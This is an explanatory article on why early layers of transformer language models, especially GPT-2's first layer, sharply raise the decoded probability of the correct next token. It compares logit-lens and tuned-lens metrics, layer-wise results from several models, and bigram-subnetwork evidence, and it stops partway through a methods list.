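# The first-layer jump in language models: why early layers suddenly assign more probability to the correct token

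## What does an early-layer top-1 or top-5 spike measure?

A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers can stop after any layer, convert the intermediate result into probabilities, and score them against the text that actually follows. The first-layer jump is a pattern in some models where this score is close to zero before the first layer and several times higher just after it, while the next few layers add little. The jump is easy to misread because layer-by-layer plots show at least five different quantities under similar names, and one can change without the others changing.

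### How a transformer arrives at a prediction

These models are transformers, the design behind GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model, used in much of this research) and most language models since. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 in GPT-2's case. Its embedding matrix holds a vector for each token, which is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text, and GPT-2 also adds a vector that marks the token's position, which gives the embedding output. At this point, each token's vector contains no information about the tokens before it.

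From here on the model keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at a given depth is a hidden state. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the step as a plain addition. With h_0 for the embedding output and h_l for the hidden state after layer l, it reads

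h_l = h_(l−1) + F_l(h_(l−1))

where F_l stands for everything that layer l computes. (F_l also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.)

A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions. The MLP transforms each position separately. In the smallest GPT-2, it expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to 768.

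After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities in three steps. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard scale. The unembedding matrix then turns it into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Finally, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Training compares the output at each position with the *next* token in the text. The vector that starts as a representation of "New" must therefore become a prediction of the token that follows "New", but the architecture doesn't determine where in the layer stack this change happens.

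### Decoding a layer before the last

The simplest way to look for that change is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It takes the hidden state after layer l and applies the model's own closing steps to it, as if no layers remained:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, Norm is the final normalisation, and p_l is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. At the last layer the formula returns the model's real output, and *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses this as a check on every prompt. At any earlier layer the distribution is hypothetical, since the model never emits it. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10, and that information those layers rely on may never appear among the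 top-ranked tokens.

*U-Space* (2026) points out that leaving out the remaining layers amounts to treating them as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. Two methods developed after the logit lens replace that assumption. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues applies an affine map (a matrix and a constant vector, fitted to each layer) to the hidden state before the logit lens, which gives softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l h_l + b_l)). The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) first multiplies the hidden state h_l by J_l, the average derivative of the final hidden state with respect to h_l, which gives softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)).

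That average covers effects on later positions as well as the current one. A token that ranks high under the J-lens is therefore one the model tends to produce now or later, so scoring it only against the next token is slightly unfair.

### Five quantities with similar names

Let y be the correct token, meaning the one that actually comes next in the text. It need not be the only sensible continuation. Five measures are in common use:

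- The probability of the correct token is p_l(y), usually as an average over many positions.
- Top-1 accuracy is the share of positions at which y has the highest probability in the vocabulary.
- Top-5 accuracy is the share of positions at which y is among the five tokens with the highest probability.
- Top-1 probability, which many papers call confidence, is the largest value in p_l, whichever token has it and whether or not that token is correct.
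- Agreement is the share of positions at which the top-ranked token at layer l is also the top-ranked token at the last layer.

Some papers report the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability (the cross-entropy) or the exponential of the average cross-entropy (the perplexity). Both fall as the probability rises, so a jump in probability appears as a drop in either metric.

Rank and probability constrain each other only loosely. A correct token with more than half of the probability must rank first. One with more than a sixth must be in the top five, because otherwise five other tokens would each have at least as much and the total would exceed one. But when the distribution is nearly flat, a token can reach the top five with a fraction of a percent. *LLM Microscope* (2025) treats the target token's rank and cross-entropy as separate features, and describes rank and probability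 as only loosely correlated. A spike in top-5 accuracy therefore means that the correct token is in the top five more often, though it may still have very little probability.

Agreement is the measure that readers most easily mistake for accuracy. At the last layer, agreement is 100% by definition, whereas accuracy depends on how predictable the text is. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) measured a final top-1 accuracy of 39.0% for GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia passages. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) plots a "logit lens accuracy" that climbs towards 100% in two speech models. It counts a layer as correct when the layer's top three tokens include the final layer's first choice, so the curve measures agreement and could climb just as high if the models' final predictions were always wrong.

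Other works use clearer names. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein models, uses "top-1 overlap", and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) uses "decision flip rate", which is 100% minus agreement. The rank plots in *interpreting GPT* also track the model's eventual first choice, which, as the post notes, is not the true token.

"Confidence" has at least two meanings. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) defines it as the probability of the top-ranked token, and also uses a second version that considers only two answer letters. The paper notes that in the middle layers the top-ranked token is often an ordinary word rather than an answer. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) defines a layer's confidence as the probability it gives to the model's final prediction. The top-token and final-prediction definitions can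 produce opposite curves at an early layer, since the layer can give nearly all its probability to one token and almost none to the token the model finally predicts.

Accuracy also depends on the set of candidates being ranked. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) reports layer-wise accuracy on multiple-choice questions and ranks only the four answer options, so random ranking would score 25%. Over GPT-2's whole vocabulary, random ranking would score about 0.002% for top-1 and 0.01% for top-5. An early-layer accuracy of a few percent is therefore far above chance over the whole vocabulary but below chance on four-option questions.

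### Where the first layer begins

A first-layer jump is a rise in a next-token score from the embedding output (h_0) to the first layer's output (h_1) that is large compared with the gains in the next few layers. "First layer" means the first transformer block, including both attention and MLP. Identifying a jump on a plot requires both h_0 and h_1, but many plots include only one of them.

Part of the difficulty is that sources number layers differently. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes a list of hidden states with one entry for the embedding output and one for each layer. A 12-layer model therefore returns 13 entries, and entry 0 is the state before any layer has acted. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), layer 0 is the first block, so its "layer 0" is the library's entry 1. *How Language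 Models Process Negation* (2026) counts from one in a table of best layers and from zero in a related plot. Balogh avoids the problem by giving the embedding output its own row, "Emb", above the row for "L0".

Misnumbering the layers by one is harmless in the middle of a deep network, but it invalidates conclusions about the first layer because it attributes that layer's effect to the embedding or the second layer. A plot that begins with the first block's output can't show the jump, since it starts at the higher value. *interpreting GPT* leaves the input out of most of its plots because the input looks so different from everything after it, so the abrupt change is visible only in the plots that include the input.

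Hugging Face warns that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it, so applying the logit lens formula to that state normalises it twice.

### A worked example: "New York"

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and has just read "New". The correct token is "York", which comes next in the text. The probabilities below are invented, but the top row imitates GPT-2, where, according to *interpreting GPT*, decoding the embedding output gives almost all the probability to the input token.

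| Decoded probability of | "New" | "the" | "and" | "York" | "Jersey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding output | 0.950 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| After the first layer | 0.080 | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| After the last layer | 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.700 | 0.150 |

With a vocabulary of five tokens, top-5 accuracy would always be 100%, so top-2 accuracy replaces it. At a single position, each accuracy is either 0% or 100%.

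| Measure | Embedding output | After the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct token | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 accuracy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-1 probability | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with the final prediction | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Across the first layer, the probability of "York" grows thirtyfold and its cross-entropy falls from 4.6 to 1.2 nats. Top-2 accuracy rises from 0 to 1, but top-1 accuracy stays at 0 because "the" is still slightly more probable than "York". Top-1 probability falls from 0.95 to 0.35 even though the prediction has improved, because the 0.95 was the probability of "New", a wrong answer.

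Top-1 accuracy is also very sensitive near a tie. After the first layer, "York" needs a logit only about 0.16 higher to overtake "the". That would raise its probability from 0.30 to a little over 0.33, but top-1 accuracy would jump from 0 to 1. If many positions in a text are this close to a tie, a small shift in the hidden states can change accuracy sharply, while a large shift at other positions can leave it unchanged.

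If the probabilities stay the same but the text continues with "Jersey", the correct token has a probability of 0.005, then 0.12, then 0.15. Top-1 accuracy is 0 at every layer, and top-2 accuracy reaches 1 only at the last layer. Agreement is still 0, 0 and 1, because it doesn't depend on how the text continues.

Some real cases are clearer than the invented one. Balogh found that in GPT-2 Small, "Lincoln", the correct continuation after "Abraham", already ranks first at the output of the first layer.

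### What could produce the jump

None of these measures identifies a cause. "York" could gain probability after "New" for several reasons, and a plot of top-5 accuracy would look the same for all of them. No paper appears to focus on the top-1 or top-5 spike itself, so the candidate explanations come from related work on simple next-token statistics, how models use depth, and the decoding methods themselves.

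An early top-1 or top-5 spike may reflect the first layer turning the current token into a guess at the next one. Chang and Bergen (2025) found in *Bigram Subnetworks* that the first layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models sharply turns the hidden state away from the current token and towards the next-token prediction. The spike may also come from guessing common tokens, since Gupta and colleagues found that very frequent words dominate the top rank in early layers, and such words are often correct regardless of context. The model may also be using context already, because attention in the first layer can draw on earlier words. Embedding geometry may matter as much as anything the first layer computes. In a model with tied weights, where embedding and unembedding share one matrix, the score before the first layer is low partly because the embedding output decodes to the input token. Some of the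 jump may also be measurement error, if the lens misrepresents hidden states more on one side of the first layer than on the other.

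## How large is the first-layer jump, and which models show it?

The best measurement of the jump comes from GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Across its first layer, top-1 accuracy rises from 0.7% to 3.0% under the logit lens and from 3.5% to 9.0% under the tuned lens. The logit lens mostly shows no such jump in newer models. But the studies of those models use different measures and kinds of text, and in at least two of them a trained lens recovers far more from the first layer than the logit lens does.

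### The first report of a jump

In 2020 nostalgebraist noticed the jump without measuring accuracy. The main example in *interpreting GPT* is the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, reading part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. To compare each layer's decoded distribution with the model's final output, nostalgebraist used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. With p_L for the final distribution and p_l for the distribution after layer l, it reads

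KL(p_L ‖ p_l) = Σ_v p_L(v) · log( p_L(v) / p_l(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when layer l gives very little probability to tokens that are likely at the end. The correct token doesn't appear in the formula, so a layer can move much closer to the final output without any change in accuracy.

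The divergence at the embedding output was so large that nostalgebraist cut off the colour scale at 30 to keep the other differences visible. The divergence fell abruptly across the first layer, then shrank smoothly over the remaining 47 layers. Nostalgebraist concluded that after a single layer the distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input.

This was a surprise because two features of GPT-2 should favour gradual change. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so it can easily leave most of the stream unchanged. Training also penalises large weights in proportion to the square of each weight. One change of size 1 incurs a penalty of 1, whereas four changes of size 1/4 incur only 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so spreading a change over many layers reduces the total penalty. nostalgebraist therefore expected the early layers to resemble the input and the late layers to resemble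 the output, with a gradual flip somewhere in the middle.

Two readers, Gurkenglas and algon33, pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance. It changes when the two distributions are swapped, and the divergences along a path don't add up as lengths would. A steep fall in divergence from the output therefore doesn't prove an equally steep departure from the input. They suggested also measuring KL(p_0 ‖ p_l), where p_0 is the embedding output's distribution. Since p_0 puts nearly all its probability on the input token x, this is roughly −log p_l(x), which measures how improbable the input token has become.

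In an addendum to the post, nostalgebraist reported that the jump was still there but far smaller when measured against the input. The invented "New York" probabilities from the previous section show how that can happen. With the final output as the reference, the divergence falls from 3.58 to 0.43 nats across the first layer, a drop of 88%. With the input as the reference, it rises from 0 to 2.21 nats across the first layer and reaches 3.56 at the final output, so the first layer accounts for 62% of the change.

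The input token's rank also complicates the idea that the first layer discards the input. That rank drops quickly but often stays in the hundreds or thousands, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. In a text that uses "plasma" twice, the first instance remained unusually visible in later layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that the model can copy them later, but "G" and "PT", the pieces of "GPT", didn't fit, since they faded at their first appearance in the abstract. Three commas in the same passage also followed quite different paths, so the token's identity can't be the whole explanation.

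All of this comes from coloured plots of a few short passages. The plots are good evidence that the decoded distribution changes abruptly at the first layer of GPT-2, but they include no average and no count of correct predictions.

### Accuracy by layer in GPT-2 Small

Balogh reports the counts in an appendix to a paper mainly about the model's last MLP. He scored GPT-2 Small on 204,800 tokens of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with both the logit lens and the tuned lens. The table below gives his results, with the layer he calls L0 labeled as layer 1. Each gain is the difference from the previous row, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of tokens for which the correct token first reaches rank 1 at that layer under the tuned lens.

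| After layer | Logit lens top-1 | Gain | Tuned lens top-1 | Gain | First correct here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding output | 0.7% | | 3.5% | | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 2.3 | 9.0% | 5.5 | 6.2% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.9 | 9.7% | 0.7 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 3.9% | 0.0 | 10.7% | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 1.1 | 11.7% | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.9 | 12.6% | 0.9 | 1.3% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 2.7 | 16.2% | 3.6 | 4.0% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 2.2 | 19.0% | 2.8 | 3.4% |
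| 8 | 17.0% | 6.2 | 24.6% | 5.6 | 5.9% |
| 9 | 22.7% | 5.7 | 29.7% | 5.1 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 6.8 | 34.9% | 5.2 | 5.9% |
| 11 | 34.4% | 4.9 | 37.3% | 2.4 | 3.7% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 4.6 | 39.0% | 1.7 | 3.0% |

The correct token never reaches rank 1 for the remaining 53.0% of tokens.

Under both lenses, the first layer's gain is at least twice that of any of the next four layers, but its share of the model's total gain differs. Under the tuned lens, the first layer adds 5.5 points, which nearly equals the largest gain at any layer (5.6 points, at layer 8) and exceeds the combined gain of layers 2 to 5. This is about 15% of the total rise from embedding output to final prediction. Under the logit lens, the first layer contributes 6% of the rise, less than the 8.3% it would contribute if all twelve layers gained equally, and its gain is only a third of layer 10's. The jump looks dramatic under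 the logit lens because accuracy starts so low that it more than quadruples, even though 97% of the top-ranked tokens are still wrong after the first layer.

If the 204,800 tokens were independent, an accuracy of 3% would have a standard error of about 0.04 percentage points. Tokens from the same article aren't independent, but the gain of 2.3 points is still far too large to be sampling error.

The last column shows that more tokens become correct for the first time at layer 1 than at any other layer (6.2%, compared with 6.0% at layer 9). Other tokens become wrong there. At the embedding output, 3.5% of tokens were correct. After layer 1, 9.0% are correct, but 6.2% are new, so only 2.8% were also correct at the embedding output. The other 0.7% of all tokens went from correct to wrong. Over the whole model, about 47% of tokens are correct at some depth, but only 39% are correct at the end.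 The table doesn't show how many of the tokens that first become correct at layer 1 are wrong at the end.

Balogh compares one early success with two late ones. After "Abraham", "Lincoln" reaches the top rank early and stays there to the end, although the last MLP slightly lowers its probability. In a sentence about astronauts landing in 1969, "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 11, and in a sentence about the speed of light, "second" reaches the top rank only at layer 12. The Lincoln case is the easiest of the three to explain, since the name follows almost automatically from "Abraham".

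Balogh describes three phases and doesn't single out the jump. He reports gains of about one to two points per layer in the first, "scaffold" phase, but averaging obscures the difference between layer 1 and its neighbours. His data cover only one small model, one kind of text and top-1 accuracy, so the data don't show whether the jump in top-5 accuracy is larger or smaller.

### Newer models under the logit lens

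In later models, the correct token's probability often stays flat through the early layers. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined three of Meta's 2023 Llama-2 models, with 32, 40 and 80 layers. They wrote prompts with a single obvious continuation, such as a list of French words with Chinese translations that breaks off before the last translation. On the translation task and a fill-in-the-blank task, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English word then rose sharply around the middle, and that of the Chinese word rose sharply over the last five layers.

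The early distributions in Llama-2 were also close to uniform. Their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, was about 14 bits, the same as an even split among some 16,000 tokens. The maximum for Llama-2's 32,000-token vocabulary is about 15 bits. In GPT-2, by contrast, the embedding output decodes to the input token with near certainty.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) found low early-layer probabilities in a wider range of models. They were testing DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by contrasting the last layer's probabilities with an earlier layer's. In ten models from the Llama, Pythia, Mistral, OLMo and Qwen-2 families, they tracked correct and incorrect answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Both kinds of answer had low probabilities until they spiked at the same layer,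 so the early layers offered little to contrast. Training checkpoints of OLMo 7B show that it already had its late spike after 100 billion of more than 2.7 trillion tokens.

Gemma-2 9B, a Google model, has a very different curve in the same study. In its early layers, the top-ranked token has a probability close to 1.0, but that token is wrong and the correct answer is still improbable. A plot of confidence alone would show this as the most extreme early spike of all. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' depth, width, vocabulary size and attention design, but none of these explained why the steering methods they tested worked in some models and failed in others. They noted that Gemma-2 9B learned partly by imitating a larger model, a procedure called distillation, but they had no controlled experiment to show that this caused its unusual curve.

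The curve for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 28-layer model from Alibaba, stays flat for even longer. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the expected one-word answer to a prompt such as "The capital of France is" is near zero through the first 22 layers and rises only in the last six, reaching about 0.93 for the prompts with the most predictable answers. The curve has no point for the embedding output, but a value near zero after layer 1 rules out a sizeable first-layer rise in the answer's average probability.

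The top-three agreement that Yang and colleagues measured in two speech models is closer to top-5 accuracy. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19 and rose steeply at layer 21. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it reached 40% in the middle layers and rose again from layer 21. Kimi-Audio is perhaps the clearest case of a missing jump under the logit lens, because zero top-three agreement rules out a rise in rank as well as in probability.

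The other flat curves are weaker evidence than they look. On a plot that runs from 0 to 1, GPT-2 Small's logit-lens gain of 2.3 points would be barely visible. A near-uniform distribution can also hide a change in rank. The prompts also make early success unlikely. In the translation prompts, the model has to predict the Chinese word from an opening quotation mark, and for Qwen2.5, the answer comes right after the formatting that opens the model's turn. Neither token helps to identify the answer, whereas Wikipedia text has many tokens like "Abraham" that help a great deal in predicting the next one. Nobody appears to have run GPT-2 Small on the translation prompts or Llama-2 on Balogh's Wikipedia passages, so the existing results don't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text.

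*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, recorded the rank of the correct token at every layer of Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 over 2,500 sentences. Rathi considered the early logit-lens values of Qwen3-0.6B unreliable and left layers below 10 out of the aggregate results, so those results cannot show a first-layer jump.

A heatmap of average logit changes does include those layers, in faded colours. The main increases are at layers 5 to 10 for function words such as "the" and "of", and at layers 12 to 18 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. That suggests a later rise than in GPT-2 Small, but a token's logit can rise without improving its rank if other tokens' logits rise too. Rathi also lists GPT-2 as having 13 layers, presumably because the count includes the embedding output.

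### A trained lens on the same models

The flat curves might mean that early layers in newer models contain no usable prediction, or that they contain one the logit lens can't decode. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*. They trained a type of tuned lens for every layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on 226 million tokens of general text. For the two 32-billion-parameter models, they plotted its results beside those of the logit lens.

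The two lenses give very different results on the same hidden states. With the trained lens, the top-ranked token, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000, matches what the authors call the final token at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. With the logit lens, there are almost no matches until the last part of the model. A flat logit-lens curve in Qwen2.5 therefore does not prove that its first layers lack predictive information, although a trained lens has its own problems.

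It is less certain that the 20% reflects a jump, because the lenses start at layer 1 and there is no score for the embedding output. The share of matches rises from 20% to 35% across the early phase, which covers about a fifth of the layers on average. If the embedding output scored as low as GPT-2 Small's 3.5%, the first layer would have added more than the rest of that phase combined. But the 32-billion-parameter models have much longer vectors, which give an affine map more dimensions to use, so their embedding outputs could score well above 3.5%.

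The measure is different too. "Final token" appears to mean the token that the model itself ends up predicting, so the 20% would measure agreement with that prediction rather than accuracy. GPT-2 Small's accuracy after layer 1 is 9.0%, which is 23% of its final accuracy of 39.0%. The similarity to the 20% could be a coincidence, because the two measures can diverge.

Lombardo and colleagues also provide one of the few top-5 curves for recent models. Top-1 and top-5 matches both change continuously with depth, and the ratio between them shows how the model narrows down a set of candidates. Both curves begin after the first layer has run.

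The table below compares the results. Only the two GPT-2 Small rows include scores for the correct token both before and after the first layer, and none of the models is from 2026.

| Model and source | Lens | Measure | Across the first layer | Comparable with GPT-2 Small's accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, Balogh | Logit | Top-1 accuracy | 0.7% to 3.0% | Reference |
| GPT-2 Small, Balogh | Tuned | Top-1 accuracy | 3.5% to 9.0% | Same text and measure, different lens |
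| GPT-2, 48 layers, *interpreting GPT* | Logit | KL divergence from final output | From far above 30, an abrupt fall | No: whole distribution, a few passages |
| Qwen2.5 and OLMo2, 32B, Lombardo and colleagues | Trained affine | Top-1 agreement | About 20% after layer 1, no earlier value | No: agreement, size of jump unknown |
| The same two models, Lombardo and colleagues | Logit | Top-1 agreement | Close to zero after layer 1 | No: agreement |
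| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B, Wendler and colleagues | Logit | Probability of correct token | No noticeable rise | No: probability, special prompts |
| Ten models from five families, Da Silva and colleagues | Logit | Probability of correct answer | Low until a later spike | No: probability, question answering |
| Gemma-2 9B, Da Silva and colleagues | Logit | Top-1 probability | Near 1.0 in early layers | No: confidence in any token |
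| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, *Semantic Gravity Wells* | Logit | Probability of expected answer | Near zero after layer 1 | No: probability, special prompts |
| Kimi-Audio, Yang and colleagues | Logit | Top-3 agreement | Zero until layer 19 | No: agreement, speech model |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Rathi | Logit | Rank of correct token | Left out of the averages | No first-layer figure |

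## Does the first layer turn the current token into a guess at the next one?

The first layer does this in part, at least in GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of open models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. It turns the hidden state sharply towards the final prediction. A small set of weights can also reproduce bigram predictions, which are guesses at the next token based on the current token alone, and more of these weights are in the first MLP than in any other part of the model. The most direct evidence comes from Chang and Bergen, who measured angles and correlations rather than top-1 or top-5 accuracy. Their results make bigram prediction a plausible explanation of the jump but don't show how much of the jump it accounts for.

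### What the current token alone can predict

A bigram table lists how often each token comes right after each token. The invented example below covers 100 positions in a text where the current token is one of four words.

| Current token | Positions | What comes next | Top-1 correct | Top-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 10 | "York" 7, "Jersey" 2, "Zealand" 1 | 7 | 10 |
| "Abraham" | 5 | "Lincoln" 4, "was" 1 | 4 | 5 |
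| "of" | 35 | "the" 18, "a" 7, ten others once each | 18 | 28 |
| "the" | 50 | "first" 5, "city" 4, "war" 3, "world" 3, "moon" 2, 33 others once each | 5 | 17 |
| Total | 100 | | 34 | 60 |

Guessing each token's most frequent follower gives 34% top-1 accuracy, while always guessing "the" would give 18%. Real text would be harder to predict, since most tokens have many more possible followers and the table of followers would be used to predict text it wasn't built from.

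The lookup's accuracy varies widely with the current token. It is correct at 80% of the positions after "Abraham" but only 10% of those after "the". It also gives "moon" the same 4% probability after "the" in a sentence about astronauts as in one about a peace treaty. Training can't change that, because the table has only one row for "the". If the first layer works like a bigram table, the tokens it gets right should mostly be ones like "Lincoln" after "Abraham". Balogh's examples from GPT-2 Small fit this prediction, since "Lincoln" ranks first after one layer and "moon" only after eleven.

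### Where a model could store the table

A full bigram table for GPT-2's vocabulary would have about 2.5 billion entries, but the layers of GPT-2 Small have only 85 million weights in total, so any table inside the model must be a compressed approximation.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, derived the simplest form of compression from a transformer with no layers at all. Such a model looks up the current token's embedding and passes it straight to the unembedding matrix, so its logits are the entries of

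T = W_U W_E

where W_E is the embedding matrix. For a current token a with embedding e_a, the logit of a possible next token b is the dot product u_b · e_a, where u_b is b's row of the unembedding matrix. Nothing from earlier positions can reach the output. The best the model can do is to make each logit approximate log P(b | a), the logarithm of the bigram probability.

The same product occurs in every deeper transformer, because the embedding stays in the residual stream as the layers add to it. This route from embedding to unembedding is called the direct path. In deeper models, other components also predict common pairs, so Elhage and colleagues expect the direct path to mainly predict the pairs those components miss, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Their experiments used small models with attention but no MLPs, which they call a major weakness of the work.

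The direct path can't produce a first-layer jump by itself, because it is already complete at the embedding output. Applying the logit lens there amounts to reading off the direct path. After the first layer, and ignoring the final normalisation, the logit of b becomes

logit(b) = u_b · e_a + u_b · (attention output) + u_b · (MLP output)

A bigram explanation of the jump relies mainly on the MLP term. The MLP can apply a nonlinear function to the current token's embedding, so it can store associations that the direct path can't. This ability matters most in models with tied weights, where the direct path can't distinguish "New York" from "York New".

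*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a similar division of labour in a simplified two-layer model. Attention handles patterns that repeat within a text, while a feed-forward layer (another name for an MLP) plausibly stores bigram statistics from the whole training set. But a model that small can't show which layer of a deep network would store them.

There is separate evidence that the first MLP in GPT-2 Small transforms token identity into a form that later layers use. *Copy Suppression* (2023) defines an "effective embedding" as the first MLP's output when attention is switched off, so it depends only on the current token. To test whether later layers still need the original embedding, the researchers subtracted it from the residual stream just after the first MLP had added its output. Average cross-entropy over 3,000 web documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, so the later layers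 evidently don't need the original embedding.

But the experiment doesn't show that the replacement is a guess at the next token. *Copy Suppression* treats it as the vector that later layers use to identify the *current* token. One vector could serve both purposes, decoding to "York" through the unembedding matrix while still allowing a later attention head to identify "New".

The effective embedding is also incomplete, because some of what identifies a token comes from outside the first MLP. For one attention head in a late layer, the researchers kept only the part of its input that lay along the effective embeddings of the tokens it attended to. Its attention to those tokens, which had averaged 0.21, fell by a median of 0.09. When they instead ran the early layers with attention limited to the current token and the start-of-text marker, the median fall was 0.06.

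### Finding the weights that make bigram predictions

Chang and Bergen looked for a bigram table without assuming where in the model it would be. They asked whether a small part of a trained model could make bigram predictions with all the model's other weights set to zero. They call such a part a bigram subnetwork, and they searched for these subnetworks in four Pythia models and three GPT-2 models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters.

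Their method, continuous sparsification, leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a mask over them. Each weight has its own trainable number m, which a sigmoid function converts into a mask value between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight. Every mask value starts at 0.5. The sigmoid gets steeper by a factor of 1.001 at each training step, so after 5,000 steps it is about 148 times as steep. An m of 0.05 then gives a mask value of 0.9994, and an m of −0.05 gives 0.0006. By the end of training, nearly every weight is either kept or removed. The mask covers the attention and MLP weights but not the embedding, unembedding or normalisation parameters, which always stay in the subnetwork.

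The training loss has two terms:

Loss = CrossEntropy(bigram distribution, masked model's distribution) + λ · ‖M‖₁ / |M|

The cross-entropy term is small when the masked model's probabilities match those of the bigram table. In the other term, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values and |M| is their number, so the ratio is the fraction of weights that the mask keeps. λ sets how much this fraction adds to the loss. With λ at 100, keeping 1% of the weights adds 1 to the loss, so the mask keeps a weight only if it improves the bigram predictions enough to offset that increase. With λ at 0, keeping weights adds nothing to the loss, and about half of them remain whether or not they matter.

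Chang and Bergen scored each subnetwork using surprisal, the cross-entropy at a single token. In the invented table, "York" after "New" has a surprisal of 0.36 nats and "moon" after "the" has 3.22. They computed surprisals for many tokens of English web text under both the subnetwork and a true bigram table, then measured the correlation r between the two. If r is 1, the subnetwork's surprisals rise and fall in exact proportion to the table's.

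The table below gives the results for four of the models. The best subnetwork is the one with the highest correlation across all values of λ, and the sparse subnetwork is the one chosen for closer study.

| Model | r, full model | r, best subnetwork | r, sparse subnetwork | Weights in sparse subnetwork | Share of all layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.90 million | 1.07% |
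| GPT-2 Large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.73 million | 0.10% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.24 million | 8.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.38 million | 0.17% |

Every model tested has a subnetwork with a correlation above 0.95. The correlations stop improving at roughly 10 million weights regardless of model size, so the subnetwork makes up a smaller share of larger models. That makes sense if the subnetwork stores one fixed table, since English bigrams don't become more complicated as the model grows.

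A high correlation does not show that the subnetwork's probabilities match the table's. If every surprisal under the subnetwork were twice the table's, r would be 1 although the probabilities differed greatly. An r of 0.95 also leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained. But the subnetworks do generate text that looks like a bigram model's output. GPT-2 Large's subnetwork continued a prompt with "the best way to be the best to the same time", which is nonsense as a whole even though each pair of adjacent words is plausible.

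The location of the weights connects this work to the first-layer jump. At every stage of training, the first MLP has more of the subnetwork than any other attention or MLP block, though less than half of the total. The subnetwork spreads out as training continues. By the end of Pythia 1B's training, 17.9% of its subnetwork is in attention layers, mostly in the matrices that determine what attention writes rather than where it attends. That split is consistent with bigram prediction, which doesn't use earlier tokens.

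### The rotation across the first layer

A subnetwork that works alone might play no such role in the intact model. Chang and Bergen therefore also measured how far the full model's hidden states are from the input embeddings and from the final hidden states. For each layer they proceeded as follows:

1. They recorded the hidden states at 128,000 token positions.
2. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to fit a matrix L_in that maps those hidden states back to the original embeddings.
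3. They fitted another matrix, L_out, that maps the same hidden states forward to the model's final hidden states, just before the unembedding.
4. They computed the eigenvalues of each matrix and converted them into angles.

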